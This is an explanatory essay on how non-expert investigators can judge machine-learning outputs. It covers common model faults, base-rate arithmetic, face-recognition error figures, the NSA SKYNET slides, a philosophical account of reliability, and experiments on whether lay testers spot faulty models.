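# How non-expert investigators should judge the reliability of machine-learning model outputs

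## What investigators are shown, and four ways a model goes wrong

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules. Police forces, insurers, tax authorities, child-welfare agencies and intelligence services use such programs to search photographs, rank cases and draft documents. Most people who act on the results had no part in building the programs. A non-expert investigator is someone who establishes facts about people or events for a living and has no training in machine learning, such as a detective, a fraud examiner or a social worker looking into a report of neglect.

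How much a non-expert investigator needs to know is an open question. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for United States judges, write that judges do not need coding skills as long as they know which questions to ask. Whether that is enough for an investigator depends on what faults a model can have and which of them an investigator can find by asking questions.

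### What reaches the desk

A model output is whatever the system shows the investigator. A face search, for example, returns a ranked list of candidates from a database of photographs. Baker and Hobart report that the FBI ran more than 390,000 such searches between 2011 and 2019, and that the bureau said its system found the right person 86 per cent of the time when a search produced a list of fifty possible matches. Even a successful search of that kind also shows the investigator forty-nine other people.

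A risk score is a number or a band ("high", "medium") assigned to a person. Some American courts use scores in decisions on bail, parole and sentencing, though Baker and Hobart caution that not all of these tools use machine learning. A fraud flag tells the investigator only whether a case's score fell above or below a cutoff that someone chose.

DNA software often reports a likelihood ratio. A ratio of one million means that the laboratory's result is a million times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. It does not mean that the odds are a million to one that the suspect contributed, because those odds also depend on the other evidence. Much of this software uses a statistical model that was not trained on labelled cases, but, as with a trained model, the investigator receives a number from a program that he or she cannot inspect.

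Investigators are also shown generated text, such as summaries, answers to questions and draft reports. ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026) describes a 90-day trial that began in Phoenix on 1 October 2026, in which officers upload body-camera footage and a program called Draft One writes a first narrative from the transcribed audio. The officer then corrects the narrative and signs a statement that it is accurate.

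### From past claims to a flag

The fraud flag is the easiest of these to follow from start to finish. Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026), in *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, built and tested a claims-flagging model on the records of Fremtind, one of Norway's largest insurers. The records, from January 2020 to December 2025, covered about 2.5 million claims that nobody had investigated, 1,582 that staff had concluded were fraud, 1,800 that staff had investigated and closed for lack of evidence, and 148 that the insurer had refused and reported to the authorities as suspected money laundering.

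The researchers mainly wanted to find claims like the 148, but the version that worked best grouped all the investigated claims as suspicious and treated the rest as legitimate. A model that sorts cases into classes is called a classifier. For each claim, the model received 66 facts known when the claim was registered (such as policies held, earlier claims, premiums paid, and the customer's age and income), together with the answer, which developers call the label.

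Fremtind's model combines many shallow decision trees. According to *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, a program grows a tree by splitting the training cases on whichever attribute best separates the classes. It then splits each part again, and can go on until every part holds cases of a single class. In Fremtind's model, each tree is fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. The model gives each new claim a score, which is higher the more the claim resembles those that investigators once thought suspicious.

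Developers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit the model to the training data, compare settings on the validation data, and hold back the test data for a final measurement. Goldar and colleagues divided theirs by date, so they tested how well a model fitted to earlier claims ranked later ones. This is closer to real use than a random split, because an insurer always applies a model to claims that arrive after it was fitted.

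The model flags a case when its score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. Three measures describe the results. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true ones, and it can be very low even when sensitivity is high. At the insurer Fremtind, the threshold depended on how many claims staff could review, and the company considered the top 2 to 6 per cent realistic. Averaged over cut-offs in that range, the best version of the model caught about 65 per cent of the laundering cases, compared with 4 per cent for a random ordering.

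Investigators can easily miss that, with a threshold of this kind, a flag depends on the insurer's review capacity as well as on the claim. A claim ranked at the 5 per cent mark is flagged if the insurer can review 6 per cent of claims, but paid without review if it can review only 4 per cent. An insurer that reviews the top 4 per cent will flag that many claims even in a month without any fraud.

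The labels may also be wrong, because they record what the insurer's staff concluded. Goldar and colleagues found no public court record of a money-laundering prosecution in any of the reported cases, and a fraud that nobody noticed is labelled as a legitimate claim. A model that perfectly reproduced the investigators' past judgements would repeat their mistakes. None of the four faults below quite covers this problem, and the usual test cannot reveal it because the test data's labels come from the same source.

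### Overfitting, and tests that flatter

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training data that make it perform worse on new data. For example, if a decision tree keeps splitting until each branch contains only fraudulent or only legitimate claims, it may end up with a branch for bicycle claims filed on a Tuesday by customers in their forties with exactly two policies, because one fraudulent claim in the training data fit that description. The tree then classifies every training claim correctly, but branches like this don't help it classify new claims. Keeping trees shallow helps prevent overfitting, and so does stopping training once results on the validation data no longer improve. Goldar and colleagues did both.

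An investigator using an overfitted model would see a higher rate of false alarms than the supplier's figures suggested, but any single flag would look normal. The fault shows up as a gap between the model's performance on its training data and on fresh data, so only someone with both figures can detect it.

Leakage can make the test for overfitting unreliable. It occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model during training, and it inflates the measured accuracy. Suppose the claims records include a field that staff fill in when they pass a file to the fraud team. A model given that field will score very well on past claims, but the field will be empty on every new one. For this reason, Goldar and colleagues excluded everything recorded after registration. They also kept only one claim per customer, so no customer could appear in both the training and the test data.

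Leakage can be much subtler than a field that gives away the answer. *Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures*, a medical screening study, at first used a threshold taken from the test results. The revised paper sets its thresholds on the training data alone and reports the old one beside them to show how much it had overstated the model's performance.

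Here an investigator may know something the developer doesn't. Someone who handles claims every day knows when each field gets filled in, and by whom. The obstacle is access to the dataset's history, which Baker and Hobart note is not always known or available in the way lawyers expect of a chain of custody.

### Dataset shift

A model can pass a fair test and fail later because conditions have changed. Dataset shift is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a model and the data people apply it to. It comes in three forms, which can occur together.

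The inputs may change. Fremtind might introduce a new claims app that records the time of an accident differently, or start selling to younger customers. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues collected medical cases of this sort in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*. In one, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly deteriorated when the hospital switched record-keeping software, because the new software stored identical measurements slightly differently. In another, based on insurance data from more than 18 million adults, one in six diagnostic categories rose or fell by more than 20 per cent at once when American medicine moved to a new set of diagnostic codes. In a model fed with those codes, the change in coding would have registered as a change in the nation's health.

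The base rate, the share of cases in which the thing sought is present, may change. After a hailstorm, thousands of honest customers claim for dented cars, and the proportion of fraud drops. If the insurer still reviews the top 4 per cent of claims, investigators get more flagged claims than before, and more of them come from honest customers.

The relation between input and answer may also change. Fraudsters who notice that small claims go unexamined will start filing small claims, and a large sum will no longer be the warning sign it was. Finlayson and colleagues give a medical example, a heart-disease risk model that became less accurate in England, most likely because more people were taking statins, so the same cholesterol reading no longer carried the same risk.

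Investigators are better placed to suspect this fault than the other three, but not to measure it. People on the ground hear about the new app, the storm and the new trick, often before the developers do. Finlayson and colleagues therefore assign front-line staff to report such changes and a committee to investigate them. They also suggest running a model silently at first in a new setting, with its outputs withheld from the people who would act on them. This is a form of local validation, which means testing a model on cases with known answers from the setting where it will be used. Without local validation, an investigator may notice that the flags have become odd but not know whether sensitivity has fallen by a tenth or by half.

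### Class imbalance

Class imbalance means that one outcome is far rarer than the other. In the Fremtind records, about 14 in every 10,000 claims were investigated. A program that called every claim legitimate would match the labels more than 99.8 per cent of the time and would never find a fraud. An investigator can therefore learn almost nothing here from overall accuracy, the figure most likely to appear in a brochure.

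Class imbalance can affect training as well as reporting. A program that learns by minimising its total errors may neglect the rare class, because mistakes there add little to the total. *TNF based Spectral Embedding for Effective Application of Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2026) gives results for five common kinds of model trained on car-insurance claims without any correction for imbalance. All five had a sensitivity below 0.2, meaning they missed more than four in five frauds, though they recognised over 90 per cent of the legitimate claims. Most of the claims they flagged as fraud were legitimate.

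Developers can give the rare cases extra weight in training, as Goldar and colleagues did, or add artificial examples of them. Both remedies tend to raise scores. A score of 0.7 from such a model may not mean that seven in ten claims with that score are fraudulent, and the usual cutoff of 0.5 loses any meaning it had.

A conscientious investigator will learn something from a model's false alarms, but never sees the frauds it misses, because those claims are paid without investigation. A fraud team could work for years with a model that misses most fraud and still think well of it, because the team only looks at claims the model flagged. To learn about the misses, someone has to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims too.

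### Spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. In the textbook example, an image classifier learns to tell cows from camels using photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. It can do well on these photos by classifying the background, but it then labels a cow on a beach as a camel.

Goldar and colleagues saw the same risk in their insurance claims data. The number of investigations at Fremtind rose and fell over the years, not only with the amount of fraud but perhaps also with staffing or regulatory pressure. Anything that marks a claim as coming from a busy period, such as a product sold only that year, would then predict "suspicious" in the training data. To guard against this, the researchers removed some legitimate claims from quiet periods until the legitimate and suspicious claims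 had a similar spread over time.

Had they not done so, an investigator would have noticed very little, because the flagged claims would have looked like any others and some would have turned out to be fraud. Many systems offer a post hoc explanation of a flag, a display made after the prediction of which inputs are said to have driven it. The Fremtind study includes a ranking of this kind for the model as a whole. Policies, premiums, claims history and details of the claim itself account for 85 per cent of the measured influence, with demographic facts far behind. Goldar and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that the customer's background plays no part, because the insurance people buy may reflect their age and income.

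Sometimes even specialists cannot tell why a model produced an output. Baker and Hobart describe face-recognition programs that match photographs because the backdrop or lighting is similar, and say it may be impossible to confirm afterwards that this was the reason. An investigator who has both photographs can at least compare the backdrops, but a fraud examiner who has only a score has nothing comparable to check.

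### How the faults run together

These four names are useful for asking questions but poor for sorting failures, because they overlap. A spurious correlation often does no visible harm until the data shift. The cow classifier, for example, works perfectly as long as all the cows are on grass. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) examined how 287 papers used the word "spurious". The largest group, 44 per cent, called a correlation spurious when it failed to hold on new data. Only 4 per cent used the word in its statistical sense, for a correlation that is not causal. Papers also called correlations spurious because they were irrelevant to the task (36 per cent), harmful (28 per cent) or unlike anything a human would go by (18 per cent), and many papers gave more than one reason.

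Failure on new data also defines overfitting, and some writers say that a model relying on a spurious correlation has overfitted. The effects of class imbalance can also be described as overfitting. Boabang and Gyamerah (2025), in *An Enhanced Focal Loss Function to Mitigate Class Imbalance*, write that standard methods "overfit to the majority class" in car-insurance data.

Bell and Wang point out that the papers that appeal to new data rarely specify which new data, and this matters more to an investigator than the exact label. No model holds up everywhere, but even a non-causal pattern can predict well for years if it is stable. "Did you test it on motor claims from this region, filed after the new app came in?" is therefore a much better question to put to a supplier than "Does it generalise?", and asking it takes no training in statistics.

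### Generated text fails differently

The four categories come from work on classifiers, where each case has a right answer and errors can be counted. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, continues a passage with text that fits the patterns in its training data and the material it has been given. Its typical fault is to state an invented fact in fluent prose, which is often called a hallucination. In 2025, while West Midlands Police were preparing material about a football match in Birmingham, Microsoft's Copilot assistant supplied a reference to an earlier match between West Ham and Maccabi Tel Aviv that had never taken place. The trade site Commsrisk quotes the chief constable's letter attributing the error to Copilot.

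A language model can get nineteen sentences right and make up the twentieth in the same tone. Its text comes with no score to question or threshold to adjust, and describing the error as overfitting or distribution shift would not help anyone find it. A weak classifier is easier to detect because its errors become apparent over many cases if someone keeps count.

Text has one advantage for non-experts, who can check its factual claims themselves. If a model mentions a football match, for example, anyone can look up the fixture list. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test of Draft One on a past case in which the draft included a claim that someone had previously threatened a woman's life. In the footage, the woman said there had been no threats. The officer who reviewed the draft caught the mistake using the recording,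 which required no knowledge of language models.

Asking the program to explain its answer is a poor substitute for checking the recording. Thorne points out in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that the explanation may also be generated text, with no dependable link to whatever produced the first answer. As a different safeguard, every draft in the Phoenix trial contains a deliberate error that the officer must find before signing. This should catch officers who do not read the draft at all. But an officer who finds the error by reading attentively has not necessarily compared the rest with the footage, and an invented threat can read as smoothly as a real one. Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no sentence to check.

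### Is the model good enough, and is this output right?

Over-reliance is following a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is departing from it when it is right. For example, an examiner who has had three false alarms in a week might close the fourth file unread, even though the fourth alarm is correct. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. Experiments can measure it because the experimenter knows the right answers. An investigator usually doesn't, and has to decide whether to follow the model by answering two separate questions.

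One question is whether the model is good enough for this work. Answering it takes statistical evidence from many cases, such as test results, local validation and a record of how past flags turned out. The evidence should also cover reproducibility, which means getting the same result again from the same data and code, and how much results vary around an average. The 65 per cent for the best Fremtind model is a mean over four successive test periods in which the figure ranged from 57 to 74 per cent. Fremtind's model also beat the insurer's existing rules, but the insurer does not disclose by how much. An individual investigator can establish very little of this.

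The other question is whether this particular output is right. Investigators can't tell from an accuracy figure, because good and bad models alike produce both correct and wrong flags. They need corroboration, meaning evidence for the same conclusion that someone obtained without the model and that its output did not shape. In one of the Fremtind investigations, inspectors found that somebody had tampered with the engraved chassis number of a damaged sports car worth about 80,000 dollars. The car's electronics carried a different number, which the Norwegian roads authority traced to a vehicle reported stolen abroad. A routine damage assessment had started that case, but the evidence would be just as strong if a model had flagged the claim or ranked it last. An examiner's impression that the customer seemed evasive would not be independent in the same way if the examiner had formed it after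 seeing a red flag on the file.

People easily confuse the two questions, in both directions. In an interview room, people can mistake "the system is 95 per cent accurate", which describes the model, for a statement about the suspect. One striking correct result can also persuade a team that a mediocre model is sound. Baker and Hobart make a similar distinction for the courts, which might look beyond a system's test results to how it performed "in the given, factually contested moment".

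An investigator who knows only how accurate the model is overall can adopt a policy, such as opening every flagged file, and will then be wrong about as often as the flags are. To do better on a particular claim, the investigator needs evidence the model did not have, such as a locksmith's opinion of the broken door.

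## What can be worked out from numbers and simple checks

An investigator who knows the base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate can use simple arithmetic to work out how often a model's flags are right. The calculation is easiest to follow in counts of cases.

### The arithmetic of rare cases

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 (1 per cent) are fraudulent. Its model flags 90 per cent of fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and 5 per cent of honest ones (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones. An examiner who opens all 5,850 flagged files will find fraud in about 15 per cent of them, even though the model is working as specified.

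The model classifies 94,950 claims correctly, so its accuracy is about 95 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for a program that flagged nobody.

When the target is rare, precision depends far more on the false positive rate than on sensitivity. If the examiner's model caught every fraud, its precision would rise only from 15 to 17 per cent. Cutting the false positive rate from 5 to 1 per cent instead would raise precision to 48 per cent.

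If the base rate falls to 0.2 per cent, as it might after a hailstorm, the 100,000 claims include 200 frauds. The model flags 180 of them along with 4,990 honest claims, and precision drops to about 3.5 per cent. The total number of flags falls only from 5,850 to 5,170, so the workload feels much the same. The model treats any given claim as it did before, so the examiner could not tell from a single file that the chance of a flagged claim being fraudulent had fallen from about one in six to one in twenty-nine.

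A quicker way to calculate this is to divide the sensitivity by the false positive rate, which gives 18. A flag multiplies the odds of fraud by that number, so odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, which is the same 15 per cent. The 18 works like the likelihood ratio in a DNA report. The examiner can also use the odds to work out how much corroboration a flag needs. Raising 18 to 99 to even odds takes further evidence that is five and a half times as probable if the claim is fraudulent as if it is honest. At the lower base rate, the evidence must be about 28 times as probable.

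The base rate is the weak point in this calculation because undetected frauds aren't counted. An examiner can calculate the precision for a range of base rates instead. If between 0.5 and 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, this model's precision is between 8 and 27 per cent, so most flags are wrong anywhere in that range. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same when the mix of claims changes, which they may not.

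Insurers that review a fixed share of claims, as Fremtind does, can do an even simpler calculation. If staff review the 4,000 claims the model ranks highest and only 1,000 frauds exist, at most a quarter of the reviewed claims can be fraudulent, even with a perfect model. With 200 frauds, the limit is one in twenty.

### Errors per face and errors per alert

A police force can make a model's errors look rare by dividing them by a large number. From June to October 2026, police in Western Australia parked marked vans with cameras in public places and compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* gives the police figures for the first three months: 905,117 faces scanned, 209 alerts and eight incorrect alerts, or about 0.0009 per cent of faces. Those eight errors are 3.8 per cent of the alerts.

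The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) reports final totals of 1,380,882 faces scanned and 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065 per cent of faces scanned. It does not give the share of alerts that were incorrect, which is 3.1 per cent.

Both percentages are correct. A passer-by may want to know the chance that the van will wrongly pick him out, which was about one in 150,000. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong, which was about one in 32. The Eurasia Review opinion piece *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* argues that police should publish both figures, along with the interventions that followed and any errors discovered later.

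Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia proposed another denominator, the 122 people arrested. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports him as saying that the true error rate would be known only after they had all been to court, and that it would be 50 per cent if half of them were not convicted. This confuses identity with guilt, because a camera that correctly recognises a man wanted on a warrant has not made an error if a jury later acquits him.

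Anyone can also check whether published totals add up. In September, the arrests (79), registered sex offenders (114), welfare checks (8) and wrong alerts (8) added up to 209, the number of alerts. The corresponding final figures add up to 287, five short of the 292 alerts. The gap may have an ordinary explanation, such as correct alerts that needed no action, and the categories may overlap. But if all five missing alerts were wrong, the error rate per alert would be 4.8 per cent.

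Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) reports 383,356 scans and 61 alerts, one of them wrong, and an accuracy of 99.9997 per cent. These figures do not show how many wanted people the facial recognition system missed, and high accuracy does not mean it missed few. A system that never raised an alert would have missed the 60 people correctly found and still been about 99.98 per cent accurate.

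Wanted people are so rare in a crowd that the false positive rate has to be tiny for most alerts to be right. If it had been 0.1 per cent in Western Australia, police would have received about 1,380 wrong alerts and 283 right ones. The share of wrong alerts was even higher at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where 2,554 of 2,632 were wrong, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025).

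### Searching a larger database

Each scan in Western Australia involved thousands of comparisons, one for every face on the watchlist, and each comparison could produce a false match. If the chance of a false match in each comparison is *f* and the database holds *N* people, a search will produce *N* × *f* false candidates on average. Doubling the database doubles that average, as long as the match threshold stays the same.

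Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* puts the watchlist at around 4,000 people. The trial therefore involved about 5.5 billion comparisons, with nine errors, or roughly one in 600 million. With the same threshold and a database of four million photographs, the same cameras would have raised about 9,000 wrong alerts. This projection is only rough because errors are not spread evenly, and some databases hold many people who resemble one another.

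Investigators who misread the label on an error rate can easily get a badly wrong estimate. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calls 0.00065 per cent a "false match rate", a term that testers normally use for errors per comparison. Someone who read this as a per-comparison rate would expect six or seven false candidates each time police searched a million photographs. At the trial's actual rate per comparison, police would expect one false candidate in about 600 such searches.

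When detectives search a face database for an unknown person from a crime scene, a larger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but also more likely to contain a stranger who looks very like him. If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, though the best match may still be very convincing. A close resemblance is therefore weaker evidence when the suspect was found by searching ten million faces than when he came to police attention some other way.

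### SKYNET: seven couriers and 55 million phones

The United States National Security Agency (NSA) faced an extreme version of this problem when it tried to find al-Qaeda couriers from mobile-phone records. *SKYNET* (2015), a set of NSA slides dated 5 June 2012 that the news site The Intercept later published, describes the method. The agency had about 55 million phone identities seen in Pakistan and 80 measurements of how each phone travelled and made calls, but only seven known couriers.

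The analysts tested their model by leaving out each of the seven couriers in turn, training on the other six and a sample of ordinary phones, and seeing how highly the model scored the missing one. They used 100,000 randomly chosen phones as the negative cases and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

The analysts' first, simpler method scored each phone by how close it was to the average courier. In early experiments its error rate was 10 to 20 per cent, but it did "much worse" when the analysts restricted the comparison group to phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The choice of innocent cases can make a model look better than it is, as much as the choice of guilty ones can. The analysts then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. With the threshold set so that it missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of other phones.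 This fell to 0.008 per cent after they added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier".

Even a false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent gives 4,400 false alarms when applied to 55 million phones, and a rate of 0.18 per cent gives 99,000. A column carried by cur.at puts the lower figure at about 15,000 because it multiplies the rate by Pakistan's whole population instead of the number of phones scanned. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were. If there were 100, the improved model would find 50 of them among 4,450 flags, a precision of about 1 per cent. For half the flags to be right, there would have to have been 8,800 couriers in Pakistan.

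The agency also looked only at the top of the ranking. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 belonged to people it was already monitoring, while a random draw of 500 would have contained fewer than one on average. This is evidence that the scores were not random. But a person under surveillance is not necessarily a courier, and the extra training examples came from the agency's own reports, so some overlap with its existing targets is unsurprising.

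Of the phones that had visited both Peshawar and Lahore, the agency attributed the highest-scoring one to Ahmad Zaidan. The slide labels him an Al Jazeera employee and a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, but gives no evidence for either membership. He was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A reporter who travels to meet militants may leave phone records very similar to a courier's, and if their travel is the same, no amount of travel data can distinguish them.

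Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, became the best-known critic. ZME Science quotes him as saying the results would be "ridiculously optimistic" if the agency had used the same records for training and testing. But the instruction "Hold each pair out" on the slides indicates that the agency did not reuse records this way for the seven couriers. Ball's other objections are stronger. In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*, he called the random forest a good method but said the training data were too few and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate.

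Seven cases are too few to measure a model's sensitivity precisely. If a model finds four of seven couriers, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 90 per cent. The couriers an intelligence agency already knows about may also be the careless ones, and testing the model by leaving them out one at a time cannot correct for that.

It is still unclear how the agency used the scores. Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarises the article that started the controversy, which connected the scores with drone strikes. The courier slides do not establish that link, and they describe the results as preliminary. ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), a civil-liberties group's summary of another set of slides on the programme, lists "analytic triage" among the programme's processes, which suggests that analysts sorted the results before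 anyone acted on them. Another specialist told SC Magazine that the model was more likely to have been advisory, and added "or at least I would hope so". The arithmetic shows that it would be a mistake to treat every phone above that threshold as a courier's, but not whether anyone did.

### Checks that need no training

Investigators rarely have error rates for their own setting, but they can gather some evidence themselves. The most informative way is to run a known-answer trial, using cases whose answers they already know. To test a face recognition system, for example, officers could submit photographs of colleagues who are in the database and of others who are not, to see how often the system finds the right person and how convincing its wrong candidates are. This can expose dataset shift and a high false positive rate, and it is one of the few checks that reveal missed cases.

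The trial cases must be new to the model. Closed fraud files may have been part of its training data, and an overfitted model will do very well on files it was trained on. Cases that people remember also tend to be clear-cut, and those are often easy for a model too. If half the files in the trial are frauds, the share of flags that are correct will be far higher than in daily work. The examiner should therefore take the sensitivity and false positive rate from the trial and recalculate that share using the real base rate.

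A short trial without errors can't rule out a substantial error rate. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. By this rule, 20 faultless cases are compatible with an error rate of up to about 15 per cent, and it takes about 300 faultless cases to show that the rate is below 1 per cent.

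British border officials tested live face recognition at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, aiming for false alerts on no more than 0.1 per cent of faces. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) lists 2,038 faces and no alerts for the first three days. By the rule of three, the false alert rate could still have been as high as 0.15 per cent, so those days alone could not show that the system met its target. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition for immigration* gives about 7,500 faces for the whole trial, again with no false alerts, which lowers the upper limit to 0.04 per cent.

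But the trial led to only two interventions. If those were the only alerts, an officer would know just that both were right, which could easily happen even if half the system's alerts were wrong. The rule of three doesn't work for such small numbers (3/2 is 150 per cent), and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 78 per cent for the share of alerts that are wrong.

Investigators can also keep a tally of scores and outcomes to check whether about eight in ten cases scored around 0.8 turn out to be fraud. If the tally is in date order, it can also reveal a shift, such as a fall in the base rate. In the insurance example, an examiner would have about a 4 per cent chance of finding at most one fraud in thirty flagged files at the original base rate, and about a 70 per cent chance at the lower one.

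Reviewing thirty files won't show why the flags got worse, and a tally of flagged cases leaves out the frauds the model missed. The tally can also mislead if the score affects the outcome, because examiners who investigate high-scoring claims more thoroughly will find more fraud there, even if the scores are worthless.

A quicker test is to change something that should not matter and repeat the query. An officer might crop the background out of a photograph, or save it in another format, and search again. If different people come top, the ranking was fragile. If this happens after cropping, it is reasonable to suspect that the model relies on a spurious correlation with the background. With a language model, the officer can reword the question. With a fraud system, the examiner needs a test copy, because altering a live claim would corrupt the record.

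If a model gives the same answer after a trivial change to the input, that is only weak evidence that the answer is correct, since a model can make the same mistake every time. A different answer doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad, because even a good model will change whether it flags a claim that was very close to the threshold. The test also doesn't show which of the two answers was correct.

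Finally, an investigator can compare the case with those used to test the model. The police in Western Australia cite British and American tests that found high accuracy in controlled conditions. They say they use a "conservative" threshold but publish no number on the same page. The number matters because, according to Biometric Update, the British testers found more false identifications at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56 and no statistically significant bias at 0.6 or above. An officer in Perth could ask which threshold the vans used, how bright the light was in the tests, and how many Aboriginal people took part. A mismatch is a warning of dataset shift, but it doesn't show that accuracy fell, or by how much. A case may also resemble the test data in every visible respect but differ in one that nobody recorded.

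None of these checks can diagnose overfitting from one output. If a sound model errs in 5 per cent of cases and an overfitted one in 30 per cent, a single wrong answer is six times as probable from the overfitted model. That is some evidence of a poor model, but the model could be poor for reasons other than overfitting. A single right answer hardly helps to distinguish the two. Even a long run of errors on recent cases could come from dataset shift. To tell overfitting from dataset shift, the investigator would need to compare the developer's training results with results on cases from the same period that the developer did not use to build the model.

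### Are reliability indicators enough?

In *Beyond Transparency*, the philosopher Durán (2026) argues that investigators can be justified in believing a model's output even if they cannot trace how the algorithm reached it. On his account, which he calls computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. People recognise such a system by reliability indicators, which lie outside the algorithm.

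The indicators of reliability are of three kinds. Technical indicators include validation against real data and a history of successful use. Indicators of scientific practice are whether experts helped to build the system and whether it or its outputs fit with what is already known. The social indicator is open debate, in which other researchers challenge the results and settle how much evidence they require.

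Durán's main example is a face classifier that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016 from about 1,850 identity photographs. About 730 showed people who were wanted or convicted, and the model had to tell these "criminal" faces from the rest. It achieved 0.954 on a common performance measure, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen "criminal" photograph a higher score than a randomly chosen one from the other group. Durán instead treats the figure as meaning that about 95 per cent of faces were correctly classified. When Wu and Zhang retrained the model with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence against overfitting.

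Durán argues that these technical successes justify no belief about anyone's criminality. The classifier was not connected to any accepted account of why people commit crimes or how the law defines them. Tracing its workings would only show which facial measurements produced the label. The argument is persuasive against the classifier but weaker against transparency than it first appears. Durán concedes in a footnote to *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* that a tool displaying the features used could help someone see that they were scientifically irrelevant. He also says that the example is not meant to establish which approach is better.

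Durán's view is practical for investigators because they can ask for validation results, local experience and independent criticism without reading any code. He also accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another, which is a good argument for local validation. He cites IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, which by his account did well in the United States but matched local doctors' best judgement in only a fraction of cases in South Korea and Denmark.

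Durán's definition works poorly for rare events. The insurance model from the opening calculation gives a true output in 95 per cent of cases, counting the honest claims it passes. By his definition it is therefore reliable, and an examiner would be justified in believing its flags, even though 85 per cent of them are false. The obvious fix is to judge flags separately, at the base rate where the examiner works. Durán could accept this, since he insists that reliability depends on context. But then whether an examiner is justified in believing a flag depends on the precision of the flags, and indicators such as expert involvement or scientific debate are only indirect evidence of that precision.

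Durán also leaves open how much each indicator should count and what to do when they conflict. SKYNET would do well on some indicators, since specialists built it and tested it on couriers left out of the training, and couriers plausibly travel in distinctive ways. It would do badly on open debate because it was secret, and its validation rested on seven people. An analyst with one name from the top 500 would learn more by drawing fifty other names from that list at random, investigating them by other means and counting the couriers than by weighing these indicators.

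## Experiments on whether lay people notice a faulty model

The calculations and checks described so far only help investigators who think to use them. Researchers have also tested whether people notice a faulty model without prompting. The researchers build a model with a known fault, or pick cases that a model gets wrong, and show volunteers the outputs. In some experiments, volunteers judge the model as a whole by saying whether they would recommend it. In others, they answer questions with the model's help, and the researchers count how often they follow its wrong answers.

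### Dogs and their backgrounds

Researchers can easily plant a spurious correlation in a model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to tell ten dog breeds apart, using photographs in which they had given each breed its own background. For example, all the Great Pyrenees appeared in snow and all the Yorkshire terriers in bamboo.

The researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling such classifiers. The testers saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with the model's answers and a heat map, which colours the parts of a photograph that supposedly drove the answer. The simplest kind of heat map shows how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages 50 such maps, made from copies of the photograph with random noise added. Integrated gradients adds up the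 effect of each pixel as the photograph fades in from black. The testers then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

With the simple map and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients it was 3 for both, and the faulty model's average was slightly higher (3.05 against 2.81). Even with the better displays, some testers recommended the faulty model. Most testers said that its heat maps had not highlighted the part of the photograph they expected, but they did not firmly reject the model. The photographs they saw had the same misleading backgrounds as the training data, so the model probably named most of the breeds correctly, which may have reassured them.

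It is also unclear how much the heat maps helped, because every tester had one. Testers could have noticed that a beagle in a canyon was odd from the picture alone.

Testers had much less trouble when the answers were visibly wrong. One model was trained on photographs with randomly assigned breed names, and another had its last layer reset to random values. In a third test, a sound model was given breeds that were missing from its training data, an extreme case of dataset shift. Testers rejected the model each time, mainly because they could see that the breed name was wrong and seldom because of the heat map. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may depend on the task, since many people know something about dogs. A fraud examiner who sees a score of 0.7 has no such knowledge to check it against. More than 80 per cent of the testers also had experience with machine learning, so people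 without any might well have done worse.

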